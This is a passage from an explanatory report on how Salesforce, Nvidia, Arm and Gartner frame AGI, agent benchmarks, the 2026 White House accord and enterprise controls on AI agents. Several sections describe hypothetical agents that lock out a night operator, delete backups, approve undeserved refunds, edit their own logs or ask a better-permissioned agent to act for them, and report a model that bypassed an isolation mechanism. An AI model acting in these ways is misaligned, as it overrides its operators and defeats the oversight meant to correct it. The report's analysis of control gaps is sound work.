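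Five months later, a much smaller model had caught up with the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the single-turn tests. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CRMWeaver*, took an open model that had scored about 20%, trained it on business tasks and gave it a memory of successful methods. The resulting model averaged 55.6% for the business-facing company and 57.1% for the consumer one. Strong results on database questions raised those averages, but the model scored only 27.3% and 31.3% on policy compliance, against 41% and 42% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Policy compliance tests whether an agent can tell if a quote or a proposed solution follows company rules, so a buyer who compared only the averages might pick the model that is worse at applying them.

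### Results from 2026

The 2025 scores are out of date. In October 2026, Salesforce's researchers published *CRM-Agent-Bench*, which has 555 multi-turn tasks in nine areas of business. Sixteen AI systems passed between 64.32% and 83.60% of the tasks. To pass a task, an agent must pass every check set for it. Depending on the task, the checks cover which actions the agent took and in what order, what it told the user, and whether it left protected records alone.

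The tasks differ from those in CRMArena-Pro, so the difference between 35% and 83.60% doesn't measure progress. Still, agents now complete most of a demanding set of multi-turn tasks, whereas in 2025 the best of them failed about two-thirds. The top system failed 91 of the 555 tasks, about one in six, so it is still far from working "flawlessly". Agents score lower on other tests. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark from Salesforce's competitor ServiceNow, the best model succeeded 51.1% of the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

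*EGI-BENCH* measures EGI by combining eight benchmarks, including CRMArena, into a single score with six dimensions. In a quick version of the test, 14 models scored between 39.4 (GPT-4o mini) and 66.6 (GPT-5.5). GPT-5.5 led on completing tasks and on planning, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on safety and abstention, which includes holding back when a model shouldn't act. As with the CRMArena-Pro averages, a cautious company shouldn't necessarily choose the model with the highest total.

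### A consistent agent with the wrong goal

Salesforce's framing has an advantage over other companies' definitions of AGI because buyers can turn it into specific requirements, which they could not do with McKinsey's checklist. A bank can ask a vendor for an agent's success rate on the bank's own cases, its refusal rate on confidential requests, and a record of how often it was right when it reported 95% confidence, then write minimum figures into the contract.

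The main weakness of Salesforce's goal is that it treats failure as inconsistency. Suppose the shop had trained its refund agent to close complaints quickly, and the fastest way was to approve every request. The agent would be perfectly predictable. It could even be well calibrated, with complaints closing 97% of the time when it reported 97% confidence that they would. On a test that measured closed complaints, it would look like a Champion even though it was approving refunds the shop didn't owe.

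Salesforce could fairly reply that such an agent isn't EGI, because Salesforce's definition of capability requires value "aligned with business goals" and its definition of consistency requires following the rules, which presumably include a refund policy. But these definitions only help if someone tests whether agents meet them. Salesforce's newer benchmarks go further than CRMArena-Pro in testing this. The test in *Salesforce Koa* (2026) fails an agent for taking a forbidden action, and *CRM-Agent-Bench* checks protected records. Neither would catch an agent that did harm nobody had thought to forbid. The agent that revokes a night operator's access would pass unless the test's designers had protected the operator's permissions.

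Salesforce also puts a lot of trust in simulation, which it compares to stress-testing an aircraft before launch. But simulations, like Mecalux's pilot projects, are weaker evidence of how an agent will behave if it can tell them apart from real work.

Salesforce would probably answer that the limits around an agent matter more than its goals. It said in a 2025 announcement that guardrails on Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, ensure that "agents act within predefined limits". This is a good answer for the refund agent, because a cap of $100 per refund and $5,000 per day would limit the losses whatever the agent was trying to achieve. Using many specialised agents also helps, because each needs less access.

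Salesforce's answer is weaker for an agent that looks for ways around its limits, a case its texts on EGI don't discuss. Savarese writes that the readiness measures "aren't defensive measures against AGI", and he doesn't say who could shut an agent down. Salesforce's *Less Hallucinations, More Trust* describes a Trust Layer that hides personal data, scans messages for toxic content and looks for hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. None of these would stop a polite message approving an undeserved refund.

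Agents are also getting more access. In August 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced a partnership with Anthropic that combines Claude's reasoning with Salesforce's data, workflows and governance. The partnership runs on AIforce, which brings "all your business data and workflows to any agent". Keeping the rules in separate software is sensible because they then don't depend on the model's judgment. But an agent that can reach everything is safe only if the customer has set every permission correctly.

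### Has the term caught on?

Journalists reported EGI as Salesforce's idea, and a few companies have adopted it. The consultancy Argano repeated Salesforce's athletic comparison in *Why Your AI Strategy Might Already Be Obsolete*, telling readers that their AI is "a Prodigy, not a Champion". In 2026, Kasadara's *Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI)* still called it "Salesforce's term".

The most prominent person outside Salesforce to use the term is Prem Natarajan, chief scientist at the bank Capital One, who gives it a different meaning. In SiliconANGLE's *The AGI debate is misguided. The bigger potential is Enterprise General Intelligence* (2025), he described systems that set goals and act on them "without constant human oversight", and that build software connections they lack. People would remain as auditors and judges. He emphasizes autonomy more than consistency, and a system that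 can add its own connections is harder to keep within predefined limits.

In SiliconANGLE's *Forget AGI. The real prize is enterprise AGI* (2026), the analysts Dave Vellante and George Gilbert define a similar term, "enterprise AGI", differently, as intelligence that is unique to each company and owned by it. A buyer who asks what "enterprise general intelligence" is could therefore get three different answers, and would do better to ask for the test results.

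In October 2026, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, renamed AIForce "SIForce" and wrote that "the era of Super Intelligence is here" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce renames AIForce to SIForce after Trump's push*). He was following President Trump's order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence", though the order doesn't apply to private companies. The new name doesn't indicate what the product can do, but it fits awkwardly with Savarese's argument that businesses should ignore science fiction and look for "boring breakthroughs".

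## Nvidia and Arm: AGI as a set of tests and as a label

Chip suppliers have a commercial reason to describe AGI as close, because the companies trying to build it buy their products. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that AGI already exists, while IBM's Krishna gives current technology at most a 1% chance of reaching it. Arm has put "AGI" in the name of one of its processors.

### How Huang's answer changes with the test

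In 2023 and 2024, Huang defined AGI by performance on tests. At the DealBook Summit in New York in November 2023, he described it as a computer that could complete tests of basic intelligence about as well as an ordinary person, and he expected it within five years. At a Stanford forum the following March, he repeated the five-year estimate but broadened the tests to include any that people could think of. He added that AGI could be much further away under other definitions, because scientists disagree about how the mind works and engineers need a defined goal.

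Exams have an advantage over a list like McKinsey's because someone can mark them, but the result depends on which exams are chosen. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage. A month of work at a law firm would quickly reveal that gap, but a list of bar exams and maths papers would not, because nobody has to remember last week's clients to pass them.

By November 2025, Huang seemed less interested in the exams. On a panel of AI pioneers in London, he said AI already had enough general intelligence to be useful to society, and that the question had become academic.

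In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman offered Huang a different test, which was whether an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Fridman asked whether that was five, 10, 15 or 20 years away. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*).

Huang's explanation made the test much easier. He pointed out that Fridman had specified a billion but hadn't said "forever". He said an AI agent might create a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each before the business folded. Two billion users would bring in $1 billion in revenue, but few investors would value a company at $1 billion if they expected it to fold within months. Huang called this outcome only "possible" and gave no example of an AI that had done it, so by "achieved" he seems to have meant that he couldn't rule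 it out.

About two minutes later, Huang said the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were "zero percent". Fridman had introduced the test as an AI that could "essentially do your job", and by Huang's estimate these agents could not.

Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, noted that recent research papers had concluded that AGI had not been achieved and had proposed new ways to measure it. Huang and Krishna may disagree less than it sounds, since Krishna was not talking about short-lived apps.

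Huang's answer to Fridman doesn't settle whether his original forecast was right. In March 2024, he predicted that AI would pass every exam people could devise within five years. That period runs to March 2029, and an AI that could launch a hit app might still fail some of those exams.

None of these tests covers whether people can control the AI. That matters more for the test of running a company than for the exams, because an AI needs very little access to sit an exam. To run a company, it would need access to bank accounts and customer data and the authority to hire people, so its owner would need a reliable way to revoke them.

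### Risks in interviews and risks in filings

After answering Fridman's question about AGI, Huang turned to jobs. He accepted that AI "will eliminate many tasks", but his main example was radiology, a profession that researchers had predicted would end once software could read scans. He said that the software became superhuman, yet the number of radiologists grew, and that the "alarmist warning went too far" and scared people away from a job society needed. The example is a useful case of a failed forecast, but it covers only one profession and is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, where wrongly reassuring people could do far more harm than wrongly alarming them.

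Nvidia's clearest statement on loss of control came from its chief scientist, Bill Dally, at a US Senate hearing on 12 September 2023. He called uncontrollable AGI "science fiction and not reality" and argued that people would always decide how much power to give AI. In its account of the testimony, Nvidia added that existing laws apply to AI's risks and that developers "set limits for AI models when they train them".

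Those limits have since proved less dependable than Dally suggested. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. This was far from a permanent loss of control, but it weakens the argument that AI can't escape its limits because developers set them. Dally is right that people choose how much access to grant, but they may find it hard to withdraw that access later.

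In Paris in June 2025, Huang said that anyone who wanted safe AI should develop it in the open. He accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this.

Nvidia is more cautious in its filings than its chief executive is in interviews. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, it warned investors that AI with unintended consequences, or with controversial effects on employment, privacy or human rights, could damage its reputation and expose it to legal liability. It also warned that governments worried about misuse could restrict the products that companies use to train large models. US securities law requires companies to disclose the main risks of owning their shares, and investors can sue over a misleading report. They can sometimes sue over an interview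 too, but an opinion like "I think we've achieved AGI" gives them weak grounds.

The filing still can't replace an account of loss of control, because it deals with harm to Nvidia. A supplier could earn money from a dangerous system until the day it did damage, so a list of threats to the company's revenue may leave out threats to everyone else. Regulation could even protect the public while hurting Nvidia, since a rule that slowed the training of risky models would also reduce chip sales.

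### Arm's AGI CPU

In the same week as Huang's podcast appearance, Arm (2026) announced the "Arm AGI CPU", developed with Meta. Arm had previously designed chips and parts of chips for other companies to produce, and this was the first data-centre processor of its own. A CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's programs. In an AI data centre, accelerators such as Nvidia's do most of the arithmetic, while the CPU assigns the work and moves the data.

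Arm's announcement describes the chip as "for agentic AI infrastructure". In a blog post on why it created the chip, Arm says that CPUs in data centres now also have to coordinate large numbers of AI agents. Both descriptions concern running the agents that companies already have, which a processor can do whether or not any of those agents is as capable as a person.

Customers describe Arm's chip in similar terms. ITPro's *Arm's new CPU represents a major shift* reports that OpenAI expects it to strengthen "the orchestration layer that coordinates large scale AI workloads". The article also lists Cloudflare, SAP and SK Telecom as customers with uses beyond agents. On Arm's product page, Andrew Feldman of the chipmaker Cerebras refers to "AGI-class infrastructure". The phrase makes AGI sound like a grade of equipment, but Feldman doesn't say what would qualify.

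The name is therefore best read as a brand. AWS, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also use Arm's designs in data-centre processors, with names such as Graviton, Axion, Cobalt and Vera.

A buyer can ignore the name and check the specifications, which would matter just as much to someone who thought AGI was impossible. SiliconANGLE's *Arm launches 136-core AGI CPU for data centers* (2026) reports Arm's best-case figures, which are more than twice the performance per rack of Intel's chips and savings of up to $10 billion per gigawatt of data-centre capacity. That would save up to an eighth of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at Krishna's estimate of $80 billion, or up to a fifth at the $50 billion that Prickett Morgan had heard.

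The label could still cause confusion. If a hospital's purchasing policy required a safety review for anything described as AGI, staff would have to review the processor, but an AI agent able to lock out the night operator could avoid review if it were described as "workflow software".

The chip has some relevance to control because software on the CPU schedules the agents' work, and an operator could use that software to cap the number of agents or stop them. Arm promotes the chip mainly on performance, efficiency and cost.

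### What Nvidia promised under the White House accord

Nvidia's most specific commitments on control come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Huang signed on 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it too, along with leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote the draft. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Huang helped shape the text and win support for it. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed.

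Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
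- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives the reports

The accord is much clearer about who is responsible than the explainers from AWS, Databricks, Bain and Mecalux, but less clear about how anyone would stop a model. Its most relevant provision is a request that companies ensure their models don't hack into other systems. Deutscher describes this as a call for systems that can block such attacks.

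The auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This test is close to engineering control and can miss the same harmful behaviour. An agent that deletes a company's backups to cut the storage bill could pass, because it may be working as its designers intended.

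The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| What each company should have | Due |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
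| Minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The last commitment is the weakest. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim" to have the committee meet. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Because the standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor, the auditor may at first have little to audit against.

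The accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the day of the signing, Amodei said that AI "has very real risks" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). He has called for a slowdown in AI development, while Huang thinks alarm has done harm. Both signed the accord, which suggests that it doesn't commit anyone to a view of how likely a catastrophe is.

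Nvidia had made a similar promise on the day Dally testified in 2023, when it joined IBM, Salesforce and five other companies in a set of voluntary pledges. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes these pledges, which included testing models internally and externally before release. The 2026 accord adds the board committee and, since December, the dates.

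The duties fit Nvidia awkwardly because they apply to models, though Nvidia does have some. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, has 550 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, while Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, scored 53.9. Nvidia could reasonably say that Nemotron 3 Ultra isn't a frontier model, in which case the company's auditor might have little to do.

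Even if the auditor examines Nemotron, the model's weights are public, so Nvidia can test it before release but can't monitor copies on other people's computers. A customer could download Nemotron and later retrain it to help with cyberattacks, and Nvidia's own controls might not detect this.

The accord's four layers do not cover chips. OpenAI trains models on the chips, but it is responsible for monitoring those models. This follows from the accord's principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The division of labour is sensible because OpenAI can test a model's behaviour far more easily than its chip supplier can.

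A chipmaker could in principle build in a way to disable its hardware remotely, a control its customers can't offer. Nvidia opposes this. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that hackers could exploit a kill switch built into a chip. The objection is serious, since an attacker who gained access to the switch might shut down a hospital's computers. But without a kill switch, stopping a dangerous model is left to whoever is running it.

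## Gartner's ratings of AGI and their use by buyers

Companies often buy the AI models they run from other firms, and many consult an industry analyst before they buy. Industry analysts study technology markets and sell advice to the people who choose software and equipment for large organisations. In its description of a 2016 book about analyst firms, the University of Edinburgh Business School called this a $6 billion industry of several hundred companies, with Gartner as the clear leader.

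Gartner sells research reports, conversations with its analysts and help in choosing suppliers. Its best-known products are charts. The Magic Quadrant sorts the suppliers in one market into four boxes, the best of which is "Leaders". The Hype Cycle, which the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn first drew in 1995, shows how expectations of a technology rise, fall and recover. According to Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*, the company produces more than 130 Hype Cycles a year, covering over 1,900 innovations.

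### How a Hype Cycle works

The vertical axis measures expectations, and the horizontal axis relates them to the technology's proven value over time, as Gartner explains. Each technology is a dot on a curve with five stages:

- Innovation Trigger: a breakthrough or early demonstration attracts attention.
- Peak of Inflated Expectations: publicity runs ahead of results.
- Trough of Disillusionment: the excitement wears off, and early users report poor performance and low returns.
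- Slope of Enlightenment: some users see benefits, suppliers bring out second- and third-generation products, and more companies pay for trials.
- Plateau of Productivity: mainstream use takes off.

An innovation often takes three to five years to cross the chart, and some drop off before the end. Because technologies move at different speeds, Gartner also estimates how many years each one is from mainstream adoption, from "less than 2" to "more than 10". Two technologies can therefore appear side by side at the peak even if one is a year from mainstream adoption and the other is 12. Gartner separately rates each technology's benefit (low, moderate, high or transformational), market penetration, and maturity, which runs from "embryonic" through "emerging" and "adolescent" to mainstream.

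Gartner's ratings are judgments that outsiders have no formula for checking. Its analysts draw on research, surveys and conversations with suppliers and clients, then argue with colleagues about where each dot belongs.

### AGI's place on the chart

In Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024*, the analyst Pieter den Hamer defined AGI as the "currently hypothetical" intelligence of a machine that can accomplish any intellectual task a person can. He gave it the top rating for benefit, transformational, and the bottom rating on every other measure: embryonic maturity, more than 10 years to mainstream adoption and a market penetration of less than 1%. AGI was the only transformational technology on the chart rated that far from mainstream adoption.

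Gartner's rating format suits products better than hypothetical technologies. A hypothetical technology has a market penetration of zero, but Gartner's lowest band is "less than 1% of target audience". The entry also lists five "sample vendors" of AGI, including IBM. A hurried reader could conclude that AGI was a very early product, although Gartner thought it didn't exist.

Den Hamer doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to produce AGI. He thought deep learning's reliance on probabilities made its unreliability and limited reasoning hard to fix, and that AGI would also need other methods, such as knowledge graphs, which store facts and the links between them. Krishna made much the same argument 18 months later. AI's reasoning has improved greatly since June 2024, which weakens that part of the objection, but Salesforce's 2026 tests of agents suggest that unreliability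 remains more of a problem.

Den Hamer said more about risk than AWS or McKinsey's 2024 explainer did. He expected AGI to lead to autonomous actors with their own agency, and he named job losses and an arms race among the possible harms. He thought regulations "to ban or control AGI" were likely soon, and he seems to have had only the government in mind as a controller of AGI itself. He advised companies to calm exaggerated hopes and fears, watch for breakthroughs, and build internal governance for current and future AI risks.

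The rating hardly changed in 2025. Spotlight AR's *key findings from the hype cycle for artificial intelligence 2025* (2025), a summary from a firm that helps suppliers deal with analysts, again lists AGI as embryonic and more than 10 years away. It also raises the question of who will build and control powerful AI. BigDATAwire reported that AGI "slid backward" that year on Gartner's separate chart for emerging technologies. Gartner's public summary of its October 2026 AI chart doesn't mention AGI, and only paying clients can read the full research.

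"More than 10 years" is easy to misread because it refers to mainstream adoption rather than to when AGI is first built. If a lab built AGI in 2028 and most companies took until 2036 to adopt it, the 2024 rating would be correct. The earlier date matters more for loss of control, since a single system could be enough to cause it. The phrase meant after 2034 in the 2024 chart and after 2035 in the 2025 chart, so AGI can stay "more than 10 years" away for as long as Gartner renews the rating.

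### Five views of AGI and a doubt about all of them

Gartner's *5 Ways AGI Could Unfold* sets out five views of AGI and suggests what leaders who hold each view should do or look for. It doesn't require leaders to accept a particular date for AGI.

| View | Argument | What Gartner suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is coming | Progress is fast, investment is huge, and people hope AGI will solve problems such as climate change | Look for advances that beat expectations, and follow AI that combines several methods |
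| AGI is impossible | Real intelligence needs a living body and is probably too complex to build | Check whether the hype fades and progress slows, and sometimes consider that you may be wrong |
| AGI is unpredictable | Intelligence has no fixed meaning, so AGI could take many forms and may already be here | Keep following the discussion, since planning is hard |
| AGI is irrelevant | AI that solves a hard problem in one field is more useful | Watch for new kinds of fault in more general systems, and for dates that keep slipping |
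| AGI is a vision | AGI is worth having as an ideal, even if nobody reaches it | Look for AGI in companies' mission statements and in projects that cross disciplines |

This scheme is useful for identifying what might change people's minds. For example, someone who thinks AGI is impossible should expect progress to slow, and so far it hasn't. Other signs are much weaker, such as a mention of AGI in a mission statement, which shows that the idea is fashionable but is compatible with all five views. The views also overlap, because a hospital could believe both that AGI is coming soon and that it is irrelevant to next year's scheduling software.

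None of the five views is that AGI would be dangerous. Gartner advises companies that expect AGI soon on which research to follow, but not on what they should let an AGI do. This omission is strange because Gartner's definition includes AGI autonomously pursuing "predetermined or novel goals", and somebody needs to check a system's novel goals. The forecasts on the page are also becoming dated. Gartner quotes Sam Altman's forecast of 2025 and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's of 2029, alongside others who think AGI is unlikely before 2050, and possibly even by 2100.

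Another Gartner analyst questions whether anyone can put a date on AGI's arrival. Walsh (2024), in *Maverick Research*, argues that calling a machine intelligent is more like calling an artwork beautiful than like measuring an engine's horsepower. If two mechanics with the same equipment get different horsepower for the same engine, one of them has made a mistake, but two people can disagree about a painting without either being mistaken, because beauty depends partly on history and culture. Walsh thinks intelligence does too. He also worries that narrow technical definitions will lead people to understand their own minds in terms of what AI can do.

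This helps explain why Huang and Krishna can look at similar systems and disagree about AGI, but it works less well for the abilities that make up many definitions. Whether a system remembers what a client told it last week is a matter of fact, even if people disagree about whether memory is part of intelligence. Control is even less a matter of opinion, because if an agent revokes an operator's access, the operator is locked out whatever anyone calls the agent.

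Walsh's argument is also hard to reconcile with Gartner's rating of "more than 10 years", which den Hamer had published two months earlier. If intelligence depends on who is judging, the rating is incomplete until Gartner specifies the judge.

### What "control" means in Gartner's 2026 summary

In 2026 Gartner was writing less about AGI and more about agents. Gartner (2026) argues in *The Latest Gartner Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Puts Control Ahead of Capability* that companies now mainly ask whether they can account for what AI does and what it costs, rather than whether they can build with it. Only 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents, and more than 60% expect to within two years. Gartner also forecasts that companies will cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls.

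Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* cites a survey of technology executives for the first two figures. Agents had the most aggressive adoption curve of any emerging technology in the survey. Gartner places them at the Peak of Inflated Expectations and warns that fully autonomous agents aren't ready for most business uses.

The 17% is the current share, while the 60% is an intention that would require that share to grow to about three and a half times its size in two years. The 40% is a forecast about projects rather than organisations. A retailer that starts five agent projects and cancels two has a 40% cancellation rate and still uses agents, so mass cancellation and mass adoption could both happen. The 40% also isn't a measure of how often agents get out of control, because it includes projects cancelled only because they cost too much.

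Gartner recommends four main kinds of control. The example of the agent that locks out the night operator shows how each would work against an agent that resists.

| Control | What it does | Would it stop the lockout? |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Records what AI systems do, and detects silent failures and answers that are plausible but wrong | It should record the lockout, possibly too late |
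| Policy enforcement | Applies the company's rules automatically | Yes, if somebody wrote a rule about operators' access |
| Identity | Establishes which agent is acting, so that the company can limit its permissions | Yes, if the agent's account can't change other accounts |
| Spending limits | Give each session a budget, with a "circuit breaker" that cuts the agent off | Probably not |

The circuit breaker is the closest item on Gartner's list to a stop button, but cost triggers it. If an agent gets stuck in a loop that costs $3 a minute, a $150 budget will stop it after 50 minutes, even if nobody is watching. But an agent might revoke an operator's access with one command that costs less than a cent, which would be too little to trigger the circuit breaker.

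Identity does the most to prevent loss of control, because a limit on permissions applies whatever the agent's goals are. An agent could still look for a way around the limit, for example by asking a second agent with more access to act for it. Observability has a similar weakness if the agent can edit its own logs.

Gartner's summary is mostly about errors, security and waste, and doesn't cover agents that work against their controls. It treats failure as unreliability, as Salesforce does in emphasizing consistency. One of the webinars it promotes is "How to Scale AI Agents Without Losing Control", where losing control seems to mean losing track of what agents are doing and spending.

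Gartner's advice is still better than what most companies outside the labs have published. Gartner calls governance and identity systems "prerequisite investments", which means buying them before giving agents more work. It also acknowledges that the observability market is immature and fragmented, with many products covering only one layer of an AI system, and says that companies will have to make do with incomplete tools for managing costs.

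### Do buyers follow Gartner?

The most detailed research on Gartner's influence is by Pollock and Williams, two social scientists at the University of Edinburgh. In *The business of expectations* (2010), they call Gartner a "promissory organisation", meaning an intermediary that routinely produces claims about the future and helps to shape the market it describes. They use Moore's law, the 1960s prediction that computer chips would keep growing more powerful at a steady rate, to explain how a forecast can shape a market. Chip companies believed the prediction, so they kept paying for the research that made it come true. They add that belief alone isn't enough, since somebody still has to make the technology work.

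A researcher spent almost a year watching an English council, given the pseudonym "Melchester", choose software to manage its dealings with residents. The favourite was a two-year-old company, "NewVendor", but nobody at the council had heard of it before. An IT manager telephoned Gartner for a rating and learned that its British analysts hadn't heard of NewVendor either. Two American colleagues, who together took 400 to 500 client calls a year, hadn't either. Gartner then wrote that it did not believe the proposal was "necessarily in the best interests" of the council.

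NewVendor replied that it had never sought analysts' attention because they had no category for what it sold. Another Gartner analyst met the company, was "impressed", and told the council not to infer too much from NewVendor being unknown. By then some of the procurement team had turned against NewVendor, and the council soon dropped it.

This case is good evidence that an analyst's opinion can damage a supplier, and that a later, more favorable opinion may not repair the damage. It is weaker evidence that Gartner's opinion determined the outcome, because the council was already nervous. It is also only one case, and it involves a public body. A private company might have been quicker to take a chance on NewVendor.

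Gartner's name carries weight inside organisations. A reviewer of Pollock and Williams's 2016 book, writing for LSE, recalled working on university IT projects and taking a while to realise that the "Gartner" people kept quoting wasn't a colleague. That influence is harder to measure. Influencer Relations' *Effective AR accelerates revenue growth* claims that analysts influence 40% to 60% of commercial technology deals in the United States, but gives no method. Influencer Relations advises companies on dealing with analysts, so it benefits from a high figure. "Influence" could also mean anything from reading a free report to letting an analyst choose the product.

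Gartner's ratings most clearly affect sales through buyers' shortlists. Influencer Relations' *Magic Quadrant* describes some companies that formally invite only "Leaders" to bid, and others where a manager quietly leaves out a supplier because of its poor position. In ITSM.tools' *Most Software Buyers Misuse the Gartner Magic Quadrant*, a former Gartner analyst who now works for a supplier says that buyers mistake "Leader" for a recommendation. Gartner's *FAQ* says that a Magic Quadrant is a starting point and cannot be a buyer's only selection tool.

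None of these accounts shows how many sales a rating causes. If "Leaders" win twice as many contracts as other suppliers, that may be because of the rating or because their products are better. A convincing study would compare suppliers that barely made the "Leaders" box with those that barely missed it.

Gartner lets suppliers license its reports and share them with prospective buyers, as VMware did with the 2024 AI chart, so some of the firms it assesses are also its customers. Gartner says its research has no "input or influence from any third party", but it benefits from the confusion it helps clients resolve. In *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams (2026) describe hype as having become a business in its own right.

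### Why AGI's rating probably matters less

All this evidence is about products and suppliers. AGI is not a product that buyers can compare with competitors, and none of these studies or accounts describes a buyer who changed a purchase because of Gartner's AGI rating. The rating could still affect budgets. For example, a bank that reads "more than 10 years" might put off deciding which jobs it would never hand to an AI.

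There is reason to expect Gartner's rating of AGI to have a weak effect. In *Why IT Vendors Should Take Industry Analysts (More) Seriously*, Pollock (2012) distinguishes three things analysts produce: names for product categories, which tend to last; rankings of suppliers, which are powerful but disputed; and long-range visions, which are soon forgotten. Gartner's forecast that AGI is more than 10 years away is a long-range vision. It is also unlikely to become self-fulfilling as Moore's law did, because most of Gartner's clients buy AI, and the labs trying to build AGI don't need an analyst's permission to continue.

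Gartner's forecasts about agents are more likely to change what they describe. A manager who reads that more than 60% of organisations expect to deploy agents may hurry to do the same. The forecast of cancelled projects could instead turn out to be wrong if enough companies respond to it by buying better controls. Pollock and Williams call this "counter-performativity", a term they borrow from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who used it for economic theories that make markets behave less like the theory.

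Gartner's definitions of "AI observability" and "agentic AI governance" may be its most important contribution to the control of AI, if category names last longest. If buyers learn to ask for observability and take it to mean spotting wrong answers, a supplier whose product tests whether agents interfere with being shut down could, like NewVendor, have a useful product but no category to sell it in. This is speculation, but Gartner could easily prevent the problem by adding such tests to its definition of observability.

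### How accurate is the Hype Cycle?

The Hype Cycle is a popular chart, but researchers have tested it very little. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) remarks that the chart's success with corporate clients seems to have become its justification, while researchers had hardly managed to verify it. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) still finds that few studies have systematically validated it with real-time data. Researchers have tried to measure expectations with stand-ins such as web traffic and event attendance, but these often fail to capture what people expected at the time.

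Pollock and Williams cite other critics who complain that the curve is too general and makes every technology follow the same path. They also quote the science policy scholar Arie Rip, who called it a "folk theory", meaning a widely accepted idea that is based on some experience but that nobody has systematically checked. Pollock and Williams think this overlooks the work that goes into analysts' claims. They are right that the positions on the curve aren't arbitrary, but positions based on a lot of work can still be wrong.

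The 2014 paper gives the curve some support. It showed that a simple mathematical model of how research gains influence can produce a similar shape, and that data on organic light-emitting diodes, used in some screens, roughly matched it. This makes it plausible that some technologies go through a hype cycle, but it doesn't show that an analyst can tell where AGI is on one.

Long-range technology forecasts generally have a poor record. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study in which about 38% of forecasts looking up to 10 years ahead were successful, but only 14% of those looking 11 years or more ahead. Those forecasts named the year of an event, whereas Gartner's AGI rating is much easier to get right because it covers everything from 11 years to never. Forecasts about computing may also be more accurate than most, since another study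 found that about 80% of predictions made in 1967 about computers and communication in 2000 were correct.

AI agents were not among the 29 entries on Gartner's June 2024 AI chart. The closest entry was "multiagent systems", which Gartner expected to reach the mainstream in five to 10 years. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) named AI agents as one of the two fastest-advancing technologies in AI and put them at the peak of its chart. A company that used the 2024 chart to plan its controls would have had little warning about agents, even though they were the systems it most needed to control.

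Gartner sometimes looks back at its forecasts. Pollock and Williams watched one of its analysts do so in front of more than 200 people at a conference on technology in education. He read out his 1996 prediction that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001, and asked who thought it had come true. Very few hands went up. He then asked who had many courses that were partly online. A few more hands went up, and he said that "part of it is coming". His openness was admirable, but he had replaced his prediction with an easier one. Someone could do the same with a forecast about AGI, which is defined even more loosely than distance learning.

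Gartner partly answers its critics in its published material, where it says that the chart has research behind it and that not every innovation completes the curve. The notice under Walsh's abstract describes Gartner's research as opinions that readers shouldn't treat as "statements of fact", although Gartner's 2025 announcement called the Hype Cycle method "a sound source of insight". An informed opinion can be useful without being a fact, especially if the client can question the person who holds it. A good question for Gartner is what evidence would lead it to move AGI from "more than 10 years" to "5 to 10".

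## Public purchasing rules for AI

US federal agencies have to follow the government's rules when they buy AI, whereas Gartner's clients can ignore its advice. Purchasing is a good time to address control over AI systems, because customers usually have the most leverage before they sign a contract. For example, an agency can refuse to buy a system that has no off switch.

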